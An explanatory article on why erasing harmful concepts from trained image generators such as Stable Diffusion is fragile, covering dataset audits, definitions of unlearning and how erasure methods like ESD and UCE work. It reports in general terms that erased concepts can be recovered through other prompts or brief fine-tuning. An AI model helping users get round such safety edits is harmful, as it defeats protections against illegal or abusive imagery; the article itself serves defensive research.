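# Why erasing harmful concepts from trained image generators is fragile, and what a lasting solution would require

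## How an image generator learns from the web

A text-to-image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or Flux, is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description called a prompt. Developers train these networks on very large collections of captioned pictures from the web. The networks learn to depict whatever the collections contain, including garbage trucks, donkeys and Van Gogh's brushwork, but also pornography, gore and the faces of private people. Each of these is a concept, a property that an image either has or lacks. Developers often edit a trained model to stop it from drawing concepts they don't want. Researchers call this concept erasure or concept unlearning, though "post-hoc erasure" is more exact because the editing happens after training.

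Erasing a harmful concept from a trained image generator often fails to last because of how the model learned the concept, from billions of examples that almost nobody had looked at.

### Pictures and their captions

Image generators are trained on pairs of images and text. The best-documented large collection is LAION-5B, with 5.85 billion pairs. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team built it. They began with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and extracted images that came with alt-text, the short description that appears when a picture fails to load or that a screen reader reads aloud to a blind visitor. They then used CLIP, an OpenAI model, to score how well each text fit its image. They discarded English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26, which removed around 90 percent of 50 billion candidates. The remaining captions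 are often crude. For example, a picture of an armchair shaped like an apple has the caption "Green Apple Chair".

The CLIP score measures how well a text matches a picture. A violent photograph with an accurate caption therefore passes as easily as the armchair does, and a model can learn the link between word and picture from it just as well.

### Learning to remove noise

Most of the generators in the erasure literature are diffusion models, which learn by repairing spoiled pictures. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the version that later systems built on. The training program takes a picture $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$, a grid of numbers from a bell curve:

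$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

The step number $t$ runs from 1 to 1,000, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows. Under Ho and colleagues' schedule, the picture has a weight of about 0.28 at step 500, and the noise has a weight of 0.96. At step 1,000, the picture's weight is below 0.01 and the picture is practically invisible.

The denoiser is the network at the centre of the system. It receives the spoiled picture and the step number, and its task is to predict the noise. Training lowers the squared error of that prediction:

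$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,t,\,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser's prediction, $\theta$ is its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over pictures, steps and draws of noise. After each batch of examples, the program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the noise that the denoiser predicts, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats this down to step 1.

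Accurate prediction requires a lot of knowledge about pictures. For example, the denoiser can separate a garbage truck from heavy noise only if its weights somehow encode what garbage trucks look like. But the training objective rewards accuracy over the whole collection, not on trucks specifically, and training leaves no labelled entry for "garbage truck" that a developer could later look up and delete.

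Stable Diffusion reduces computation by working on a compressed version of the picture. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) noted in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that the strongest earlier diffusion models often took hundreds of GPU-days to train because they worked on every pixel. Their design compresses the picture with a separate network, adds and removes noise in the compressed version (the "latent", written $z$), and decodes the result. Stable Diffusion compresses a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels from 786,432 numbers to 16,384. The formulas stay the same, with $z$ in place of $x$.

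### How words steer the picture

To let a prompt control what the denoiser draws, a network called the text encoder converts the prompt into vectors (lists of numbers), one for each word or fragment of a word. The denoiser receives these vectors instead of the words. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the documentation from the research group behind the first releases, Stable Diffusion uses the text half of a CLIP model as its encoder and keeps it fixed, so training changes only the denoiser.

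These vectors enter through cross-attention layers, which sit at many points inside the denoiser. Each layer computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from the picture, one for each position in the grid. The keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text, one of each for every word, and $d$ is the length of a query. For each position, the layer compares the query with every key. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the position receives the words' values in those proportions. With the prompt "a donkey beside a garbage truck", positions where the animal is taking shape may draw mostly on "donkey" while neighbouring positions draw on "truck". Researchers can plot the weights as a map for each word. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) shows such maps for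 Google's Imagen, including separate maps for "bear" and "bird" in a single picture. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the prompt reaches the denoiser only through these layers, so their key and value matrices are an obvious target for anyone who wants to break the link between a word and a picture.

Left to itself, a denoiser follows prompts rather loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). During training the program replaces some captions at random with a blank, 10 percent of them in the last stage of Stable Diffusion 1.4, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a caption $c$ and without. At generation time it makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

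$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

*A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025) gives the same rule in the form that most software uses, with a scale $s = 1 + w$:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big)$$

The sample code on the Stable Diffusion card sets $s$ to 7.5. Suppose that for one number in the grid the blank prediction is 0.10 and the prediction with the prompt is 0.14. The guided value is then 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.40. Stronger guidance makes pictures fit the prompt better and vary less. OpenAI's GLIDE and DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series all adopted the technique, as *Generative Models* (2026) recounts. The technique can also be used for erasure, because reversing the sign of the subtraction pushes a picture away from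 a concept.

Most erasure studies used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which came out in August 2022 and has an older architecture. Its denoiser is a U-Net, which consists largely of small sliding filters and shrinks the grid in stages before enlarging it again. Many newer generators instead use a diffusion transformer, which cuts the grid into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other through attention. Some of them pass words and patches through the same attention layers, so they have no separate cross-attention to edit. Text encoders have also grown. The model trained for *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) joins a transformer of 1.2 billion weights to a text encoder of about 2 billion. Results on the old U-Net are therefore decent evidence about diffusion models in general, but weaker evidence about any particular current model.

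### Fine-tuning and add-on weights

A finished model can be fine-tuned, which means training it further from its existing weights, usually on a much smaller set of pictures and often with the same squared-error objective. The developers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 made it by training version 1.2 for another 225,000 steps on pictures that an automatic scorer had rated as attractive. A hobbyist can fine-tune a model on a few dozen photographs of one donkey, and the model will then draw that donkey on request.

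Changing every weight takes a lot of memory and produces a file as large as the original model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids both. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ untouched and learns a small correction, so that the model computes with $W + BA$, where $B$ is a tall, narrow matrix and $A$ a short, wide one. If $W$ has 768 rows and 768 columns, it holds 589,824 numbers. If $B$ has 4 columns and $A$ has 4 rows, together they hold 6,144, about one percent as many. People trade these small files online and switch them on or off. Many erasure methods also fine-tune the model, using an objective that penalises the unwanted concept, and some of them ship as LoRA files. The developer, or anyone else with a copy of the model, can later retrain the weights that an erasure adjusts.

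### What audits of web image sets found

LAION published its collections, so outsiders could inspect them, and they began early. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) examined LAION-400M, a forerunner of LAION-5B with 400 million pairs, after users of its search page complained that harmless queries kept returning pornographic and violent pictures. LAION-5B's creators ran a detector over their data and flagged 3 percent of the images, roughly 175 million, as not safe for work. They left the tagged images in, partly to encourage research on curation, and advised against using the set for deployed products without careful study.

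Hateful captions became more common as LAION's dataset grew. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) ran a hate-speech classifier over 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the two-billion-pair English part of LAION-5B. The share of hateful captions was nearly 12 percent higher in the larger set, though it stayed below one percent in both. One possible cause is that LAION had relaxed its CLIP threshold from 0.30 to 0.28 to collect more pairs. The audit covered only text, and it found that filtering by image left some of the hateful text in place.

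In December 2023, Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* reported that LAION-5B contained child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The investigators found hundreds of known abuse images, some of them from mainstream social media sites, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. They compared digital fingerprints of the dataset's images with child-protection organisations' databases, so they never had to view the material.

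LAION withdrew the dataset and checked it against more than 16 million fingerprints. LAION (2024) reported 2,236 matching links out of 5.8 billion. This is an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead by then, but fingerprints catch only images that somebody has already reported. The organisation concluded that the best available filters were not reliable enough on their own, and it removed 176 million pairs from its safer re-release. Stable Diffusion 1.4 predates these changes. Its documentation states that the training data contains adult material and that the model is unfit for products without further safety measures.

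Later collections are cleaner but still contain unwanted material. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) found a significant amount of personal information in a popular web-scraped set whose makers had tried to remove it. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) filtered more strictly. They took LAION images only from the vetted re-release, then ran three detectors over a pool from several sources and discarded any image that at least one detector flagged. This step still removed 1.19 million images. A manual check of pictures resembling known unsafe ones found nothing more, but the team does not promise perfect coverage. Synthetic training pictures can also be unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues' classifier flagged 96,000 of 7.94 million images made by other generators. All these counts depend on what a given classifier treats as unsafe, so they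 are better evidence that the material is present than of how much there is.

### Where developers can intervene

A developer who wants a generator without some concept can act on the data, the finished model, or the filters around it. Concept filtering removes images that show the concept from the data before training begins. Friedrich and colleagues found that it lowers the rate of unsafe pictures but does not bring it to zero. Post-hoc erasure changes the finished model's weights or how the model runs, such as with reversed guidance. Filters around the model reject certain prompts before generation or block certain pictures afterwards, without changing the model itself. They hold up much better on a hosted model, which users reach only through the developer's service, than on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without them.

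The main objection to cleaning the training data is cost. Training the first version of Stable Diffusion took 150,000 GPU-hours, or more than three weeks of continuous running on its developers' 256 processors, and cost about 600,000 US dollars. Stable Diffusion 3 reportedly cost around 10 million. Preparing the data can take just as much computation. Aubin and colleagues used about 175,000 GPU-hours to prepare their 104 million pairs for training, mostly to write new captions. Small models have become more affordable, and Friedrich and colleagues trained theirs on eight GPUs. But requests to remove a concept, from an artist or a trademark owner for example, tend to arrive after release, and a developer who retrained for each one would pay for a full run every time.

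Editing takes very little time or data by comparison. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that removes a style or a trademarked object from Stable Diffusion in under a second, without any training images.

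## What it would mean for a model to unlearn a concept

An edit that takes under a second can stop Stable Diffusion from drawing a style on request. Whether the model has then unlearned the style depends on what "unlearned" means. Researchers have used at least four standards:

- (a) Retraining: the model behaves as if its developer had trained it from scratch without certain data.
- (b) Naming: the model does not draw the concept when a prompt asks for it by name.
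- (c) Every prompt: no prompt at all yields the concept with a probability above some small number ε.
- (d) Effort: getting the concept out of the model costs a determined user more than a set amount of work, and altering the model counts as work.

A model can pass one of these and fail another, so a claim of unlearning means little unless the developer states the standard.

### Behaving as if retrained

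The retraining standard comes from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that companies erase their personal data, and machine-learning researchers have often taken this to cover models trained on the data. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, gave the requirement a formal definition. Let $D$ be a training set and $d_u$ the data that a user wants back. Unlearning succeeds if

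$$P(\text{model} \mid \text{train on } D \cup d_u,\ \text{then unlearn } d_u) = P(\text{model} \mid \text{train on } D)$$

The definition compares distributions of models because training is partly random. The training program shuffles its examples, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. Full retraining meets the definition, and Bourtoule and colleagues sped it up by splitting the data into shards, training a separate model on each and combining the models' predictions by vote. A deletion request then meant retraining only one model. This was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on one simple task, but only 1.36 times as fast on ImageNet, a large image-classification set. A developer also has to set the scheme up before training, so it doesn't help with a generator that has already been trained.

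Nobody can tell from a finished model's weights whether it meets the retraining standard. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that different datasets can lead to the same weights. Each training step moves the weights by an average over a small batch of examples, and a different batch can have almost the same average. A dishonest developer could therefore leave the model unchanged and produce a training log in which the deleted examples never appear. Thudi and colleagues concluded that unlearning is well defined only for a procedure, which an auditor can inspect, and not for the weights it produces.

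Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, reply that such a forgery would be hard to hide. They calculated the volume of possible data that could stand in for a deleted example to within a tolerance $\delta$. Under mild assumptions, this volume shrinks at least as fast as $\delta^{(d-r)/2}$, where $d$ is the number of values in a data point and $r$ is a smaller number that depends on the model. If $d$ exceeds $r$ by 100, making the tolerance ten times tighter cuts the bound by a factor of $10^{50}$. A forger would therefore need very unusual data, which statistical tests could detect. But those tests require the training log, and someone who downloads an edited image generator usually has only the weights. The alternative is to compare the edited model with a retrained one. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) points out that this retrained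 model is either unknown or impossible to audit. Producing one would also require another full training run.

### Asked by name, or in any words at all

Most erasure methods aim at something close to the naming standard, which takes only a few prompts and an automatic classifier to test. A group at New York University, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, call it conditional safety. For a model $G$, a list $C$ of prompts and a set $U$ of unwanted pictures, the score is the worst result on the list:

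$$\max_{p \in C} P\big(G(p) \in U\big)$$

A low score guarantees nothing about prompts outside $C$.

By this test, erasure works fairly well. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and asked for ten everyday objects by name. Before erasure, a classifier recognised the requested object in 77.9 percent of pictures on average. Afterwards, the average ranged from 0.04 to 28.6 percent, depending on the method. However, the unedited model produced a recognisable cassette player only 6.4 percent of the time, so a rate near zero after erasure is weak evidence that the methods worked on that object.

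The every-prompt standard has no list. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, define an erasure of concept $c$ as ε-robust if

$$\Pr\big[\text{the picture shows } c \mid p\big] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all prompts } p$$

One bad prompt refutes such a claim, but a tester cannot establish it by trying every prompt, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{40}$ prompts of ten words each. The tester must also generate many pictures for each prompt, because the starting noise changes the result. To be 95 percent confident that a prompt produces the concept in at most one picture in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 pictures in which the concept never appears.

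Pham and colleagues (2024) did run an exhaustive search, but on a toy model that draws handwritten digits from a "prompt" of eight numbers. Allowing five values for each number gives 390,625 prompts, and allowing six gives 1,679,616. They considered it infeasible to search with many more values. They suggest measuring the simplest prompt that yields the concept with a probability above ε, so that an erasure counts as better if users need longer or more precise inputs to defeat it. Nobody can compute this exactly on a full-sized model either. A mathematical proof would avoid the search, but Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that researchers do not yet understand image generators well enough to write one.

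### Counting the effort

Creţu and colleagues use a time budget instead of a guarantee. They devised it for a study of filtered training data, but it works for any concept. A model is secure against a given user if

$$t_1 + t_2 \times Q_\alpha \ge t_{\max}$$

Here $t_1$ is the time the user spends altering the model, which is zero if the user leaves it alone. The time to make and check one picture is $t_2$, and $Q_\alpha$ is the number of attempts that gives the user a probability $\alpha$ of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $r$, then $n$ attempts succeed with probability $1-(1-r)^n$. Solving for the smallest sufficient $n$ gives

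$$Q_\alpha = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(1-\alpha)}{\ln(1-r)} \right\rceil$$

Suppose a developer has erased garbage trucks from a model, and a user wants to be 95 percent sure of getting a picture of one. If one attempt in five works ($r = 0.2$), the user needs 14 attempts, since the chance that all 14 fail is $0.8^{14}$, or about 0.044. If one in a hundred works ($r = 0.01$), the user needs 299 attempts, which take about 25 minutes at five seconds per picture.

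The same formula converts the 2023 results of Pham and colleagues into numbers of attempts. The rates in the table are for requests that name the truck explicitly.

| Version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Pictures with a garbage truck | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83.2% | 2 |
| Negative Prompt | 39.4% | 6 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | 19.8% | 14 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 16.4% | 17 |
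| Selective Amnesia | 12.6% | 23 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 6.4% | 46 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 0.8% | 373 |

The seventh method, Ablating Concepts, produced no trucks in 500 pictures, but its true rate may still be above zero. A method with a true rate of 0.6 percent would produce no trucks in 500 pictures about one time in twenty, and a user would need about 500 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of getting one. In general, a test of this kind supports conclusions about roughly as many attempts as the tester made.

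Erasure therefore has to make $r$ very low before a user needs serious effort to produce the concept. Creţu and colleagues mention 20 years as a possible time limit. At five seconds per picture, a user could make about 126 million attempts in that time, so $r$ would have to be below about one in 42 million.

The measure has weaknesses. Attempts are not independent, because people learn from their failures. The rate also depends on what the user will accept, since someone who insists on a photorealistic truck will need longer than someone happy with a cartoon. More seriously, a tester can estimate $r$ only for strategies that somebody has thought of, so the result is only an upper bound on the effort needed. For open-weight models, these weaknesses matter less than $t_1$. Creţu and colleagues report that existing ways of altering a model take less than an hour on a cheap rented GPU. They suggest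 that protection for open-weight models should make alteration about as laborious as training from scratch, while protection for hosted models should aim for a very large $Q_\alpha$.

### Three awkward cases

Suppose a developer erases "horse", and the model still draws a horse when someone asks for a jockey at a racetrack. Wang and colleagues use this example to illustrate prompts that omit a concept's name but describe its usual surroundings. The model passes the naming standard. It fails the every-prompt standard if horses appear in more than a fraction ε of the pictures, and it fails the effort standard if they appear often, since a user then needs only a few tries. The result under the retraining standard depends on which data the developer counts as horse data. If every picture containing a horse counts, the racing photographs are removed too, and a retrained model would presumably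 struggle to draw horses. If only pictures with "horse" in the caption count, many racing photographs stay, and the retrained model may well draw jockeys on horses, just as the edited one does.

The effort standard covers determined users but misses accidental results, as when someone who wants only a jockey gets a horse. For accidents, the relevant measure is the share of people's actual requests that produce unwanted pictures. Pham and colleagues call this marginal safety, and they warn that it cannot be calculated in advance because people who want the concept may change their prompts after release.

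A model can also combine concepts it has learned to produce one that was missing from its training data. The data might include Van Gogh's paintings and photographs of donkeys, but no donkey in Van Gogh's style. If the unwanted concept is that combination, the model automatically passes the retraining standard, because the data contained no examples to remove. It can still fail the other three standards, since a user may only have to ask for a Van Gogh donkey. Pham and colleagues make a similar point about what they call model innocence, noting that a model trained without unsafe pictures might still produce them if it had learned the concepts of "safe for work" and negation.

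The last case is a model that passes the naming and every-prompt standards but relearns donkeys after a few minutes of training on donkey photographs. Those two standards apply to the model as released, so the relearning doesn't count against it. Under the effort standard, the model fails if people can download it, but it could pass if they can only use it through a service that doesn't allow fine-tuning. The retraining standard compares the edited model with one retrained without donkeys. The retrained model can also learn donkeys from a few dozen photographs, so relearning is a sign of residual ability (capacity to draw the erased concept that survives in the weights) only if the edited model learns them faster.

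### The objection to the word "unlearning"

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), a large group from computer science, law and policy, object in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that people use the term "machine unlearning" for two different goals: removing the influence of particular training examples from a model, and suppressing certain outputs. Achieving one does not achieve the other.

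Their clearest evidence is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it did contain people's own photographs of him, from Disney World for example. By the retraining standard, this model is as free of the copyrighted images as a model can be, yet it still draws a recognisable Mickey Mouse when a user types his name.

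A developer could respond by removing more data, but it is hard to know where to stop. Bogen and colleagues give the example of Spider-Man. If the developer removes only the copyrighted images, photographs of people in Spider-Man Halloween costumes remain. Removing everything about spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue might work, but it would ruin much else. A filter around the model can block Spider-Man only if it can recognise him, so the whole system still contains the knowledge even if the generator does not.

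The sharpest criticism is of methods that edit a finished generator so that it stops producing something. Bogen and colleagues say that these methods arguably have nothing to do with unlearning and look more like alignment, the broader practice of training models to behave as their developers want. This is a fair complaint about the name, but it doesn't show that an edit can never destroy an ability. Bogen and colleagues also accept that people often really want outputs suppressed, and they think a court or regulator might reasonably accept best efforts.

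### The fragility argument

For image generators it is more useful to ask what happens to the ability itself. In avoidance, an edit steers the model away from a concept that it could still draw. In removal, the model loses the ability. The case against relying on erasure rests on this distinction, and it comes largely from the group at New York University, which includes Minh Pham and Chinmay Hegde. In steps, it runs as follows:

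1. Edits to a finished model mostly produce avoidance.
2. Users can reach the residual ability through other inputs, or restore it with further training.
3. An edit thorough enough to prevent this damages other concepts.
4. Therefore, post-hoc erasure alone is insufficient where a single failure is costly.

The first premise and half of the second come from the group's 2023 paper. Pham and colleagues found that all seven methods worked when a prompt named the concept, but all seven edited models could still generate it from other inputs without further changes to their weights. They suspected that the methods were in effect filtering inputs, and concluded that post-hoc erasure "provides a false sense of security". They did not test whether further training restores a concept, because they considered that route trivial and wanted a harder test.

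The third premise appears in the 2024 paper, where Pham and colleagues reported that stronger edits resisted more inputs but could also make the model worse at unrelated subjects. Wang and colleagues have since proved, under stated assumptions, that robust erasure must disturb concepts whose activity inside the model overlaps with the target's.

Hegde put the conclusion more strongly when NYU Tandon, the university's engineering school, announced the 2023 work. Hegde said that making these models incapable of producing bad content means changing how developers train them, and that after a model has reliably learned its concepts it is "virtually impossible to fully excise any one concept". The paper says only that there "may be a fundamental brittleness" in such methods. The group kept working on editing, and its 2024 paper proposes a new erasure method that the group considers more robust.

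The conclusion also depends on how much harm a failure does. If a service makes a million pictures a day and one in 100,000 shows a concept that its developer has erased, it produces ten such pictures every day. That would hardly matter if the concept were garbage trucks, but it would be serious if the pictures were illegal to make.

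## How concepts are erased after training

The argument that erasure is fragile starts from the claim that editing a trained model mostly makes it avoid a concept without removing it. How plausible this claim is for a particular method depends on which weights the method changes and what it trains them to do.

Many methods follow one recipe, which Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, write in roughly this form:

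$$\min_{\theta'}\ \lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta}(c_t)\rVert^2+\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_n)-\epsilon_{\theta}(c_n)\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the original weights and $\theta'$ the edited ones. The first term trains the edited model to respond to the erased concept's prompt, $c_e$, the way the original model responds to a target prompt, $c_t$, which is often "a photo" or blank. The second term keeps the edited model's response to a neutral prompt, $c_n$, from changing, but neither term measures whether the model can still draw the concept.

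### Training towards a reversed target

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) is the method that later work most often builds on. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, designed it to need only the concept's name. They wanted each picture $x$ to become less likely the more strongly the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, associates it with the concept $c$:

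$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The exponent $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose the original model gives a picture of a truck a 0.9 probability of fitting "garbage truck" and a picture of a donkey a 0.01 probability. With $\eta = 1$, the truck picture becomes 90 times less likely relative to the donkey picture than it was before.

A denoiser doesn't output probabilities, so the formula needs translating. Bayes' rule replaces $P(c \mid x)$ with $P(x \mid c)P(c)/P(x)$. The gradient of the logarithm of each probability then corresponds to a noise prediction, which gives a target for training:

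$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t)\big]$$

The bracket is the difference that the word makes to the prediction. Classifier-free guidance adds a multiple of this difference, and ESD subtracts one.

Training uses two copies of the denoiser, one frozen and one trainable. The trainable copy produces a partly finished picture from the concept's name. The frozen copy predicts the noise in that picture with and without the name, and the program combines the two predictions into a target. The trainable copy then learns to predict that target whenever it receives the name. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 such steps, one picture at a time. A recent comparison, *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), uses 200 steps.

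For one number in the grid, the frozen copy predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with "garbage truck". At $\eta = 1$ the target is 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1. Guidance then magnifies the change. At a scale of 7.5, the original model's guided value is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. If training reaches the target exactly, the edited model's value is 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.3) = −2.05.

The word's effect is the same size as before but has the opposite sign. To match the target on new pictures, the edited model still has to compute the direction toward a garbage truck so that it can move the opposite way. The unconditional prediction is 0.2 both before and after the edit. Training may shift it somewhat, since blank prompts pass through the same weights, but the objective has no term that pushes it away from trucks.

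Gandikota and colleagues offer two versions of ESD. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters, and they recommend it for named artistic styles. They recommend ESD-u, which trains the other layers, for concepts that should disappear whatever the prompt, because those layers include self-attention, which links parts of the picture to one another and helps draw a car even when the prompt doesn't contain the word "car". However, both versions use the same training target, which the program computes from the concept's name. Pham and colleagues therefore suspected that ESD suppresses a concept mainly when a prompt names it.

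The method erases styles well when the prompt names them. Thirteen people rated how likely pictures were to be by a particular modern artist, on a scale of 1 to 5. Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21, slightly above genuine work by similar artists, while pictures from ESD-x averaged 1.12. The method is less effective on whole objects. ESD-u removed the crosses from churches and the ribs from parachutes but often left the rest, and a classifier still recognised a church in 54.2 percent of pictures, down from 73.8 percent. A larger $\eta$ erases more but does more harm to other concepts. *CRCE* (2025) attributes this harm to the objective, which covers only the target concept.

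Gandikota and colleagues described the removal as permanent and said that users could not circumvent it even with access to the weights. It is permanent in that users have no separate filter to switch off. But the formula only specifies a new response to the concept's name, so it does not support a stronger claim.

Researchers still use the same target on newer systems. *FADE* (2026) applies it to diffusion transformers that generate video. The target is useful there because the frozen model supplies the training signal, so nobody has to collect "concept-free" videos, which would be hard to define and expensive to gather. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) uses ESD as a baseline for flow-matching models, which are closely related to diffusion models.

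### Solving for new attention weights

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) does without training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edit only the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers, which turn a word's vector $c$ into a key and a value by plain multiplication. They look for a new matrix $W$ that gives each concept in a list $E$ a new output and leaves each concept in a list $P$ with its old one:

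$$\min_W \sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2$$

To erase a painter's style, the developer sets $v_i^*$ to the old output for a broader word such as "art". The expression is quadratic in $W$, so setting its derivative to zero gives the best matrix in one calculation:

$$W=M\,C^{-1},\qquad M=\sum_{c}v(c)\,c^{T},\qquad C=\sum_{c}c\,c^{T}$$

Both sums run over every $c$ in $E$ and $P$, and $v(c)$ is the output the developer wants for $c$, which is the new target if $c$ is in $E$ and the old output if it is in $P$. The inverse exists only if the vectors $c$ span the text space. Gandikota and colleagues guarantee this by preserving one extra vector along each axis. Later software usually uses a term $\lambda\lVert W-W^{\text{old}}\rVert^2$ instead, which, as *Empty SPACE* (2026) notes, also helps to preserve other concepts.

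To see how far such an edit reaches, suppose text vectors have two coordinates and the layer outputs a single number, the strength of donkey features. Before the edit, the layer's matrix is (1, 0.5).

- "Donkey" is (1, 0), so its output is 1.
- "Farm" is (0, 1), with an output of 0.5, because photographs of farms often include donkeys.
- "Burro", another word for a donkey, is (0.6, 0.8), and its output is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.

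The developer sets the target for "donkey" to 0 and preserves "farm". In the formula, $M$ is then (0, 0.5) and $C$ is the identity matrix, so the new matrix is (0, 0.5). "Donkey" now gives 0 and "farm" still gives 0.5, but "burro" gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The synonym keeps 40 percent of its donkey signal, all of it from the direction it shares with "farm".

Adding "burro" to the erase list, also with a target of 0, makes the three requirements incompatible, so the formula returns a compromise of (−0.12, 0.34). "Burro" still gives 0.2, and "farm" falls from 0.5 to 0.34. The regularisation term also works against erasure. In the original edit of "donkey" alone, adding this term with $\lambda = 0.5$ changes the matrix to (1/3, 0.5), so "donkey" keeps a third of its signal and "burro" keeps 60 percent. $\lambda$ has less effect when text vectors are longer than those in this example.

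Real text vectors have hundreds of coordinates. UCE is good at blocking direct requests for erased objects. Each edit took less than a minute, and across ten erased objects, the average share of pictures in which the object was recognized fell from 78.2 percent to 2.6 percent. UCE could also erase 100 artists at once with little effect on other pictures, but general quality collapsed when it erased 500. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes later methods that combine the algebra with some training, including one that makes more than 1,000 changes at once.

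UCE works on any architecture whose cross-attention uses linear projections, according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), but it needs adapting for newer transformers that pass words and patches through shared attention layers. In the older U-Nets, UCE changes only two matrices in each cross-attention layer, leaving the layers that shape a donkey's ears and coat unchanged.

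### What the erased word should turn into

Both ESD and UCE need a target to redirect the erased word to, such as another word or a blank prompt. Bui and colleagues compared seven kinds of target for each of several concepts, including the English springer, a breed of dog. A synonym disturbed the rest of the model least but barely erased the concept. An unrelated word did about as well as a blank prompt. The best targets were closely related concepts that weren't synonyms, such as the Clumber spaniel, another breed.

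Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure, finds such a target automatically. At each step, it trains on the target where the edited model does worst, either because the model's output for the erased prompt is still far from that target or because the edit has disturbed the target itself. This makes the edit gentler, but the model still learns a substitution. It draws a Clumber spaniel when prompted for an "English springer", and the training objective doesn't require it to lose the ability to draw a springer.

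### Pushing the concept's likelihood down

Gradient ascent works on pictures of the concept instead of its name. It runs ordinary training in reverse: on a set $D_f$ of pictures to forget, it moves the weights in the direction that raises the squared error, in steps of size $\alpha$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta;D_f)$$

A denoiser's error on a picture is closely tied to how likely the model is to produce something like it, so raising the error on photographs of donkeys makes donkeys less likely. This is much closer to removing the concept than reversing the model's response to a word. But squared error has no maximum, so training can keep raising it by making the denoiser worse in general, and it is hard to know when to stop. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tried this method, called gradient ascent, on a small diffusion model that draws tiny pictures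 in ten classes. Erasing airplanes also spoiled the cars, birds, horses and trucks.

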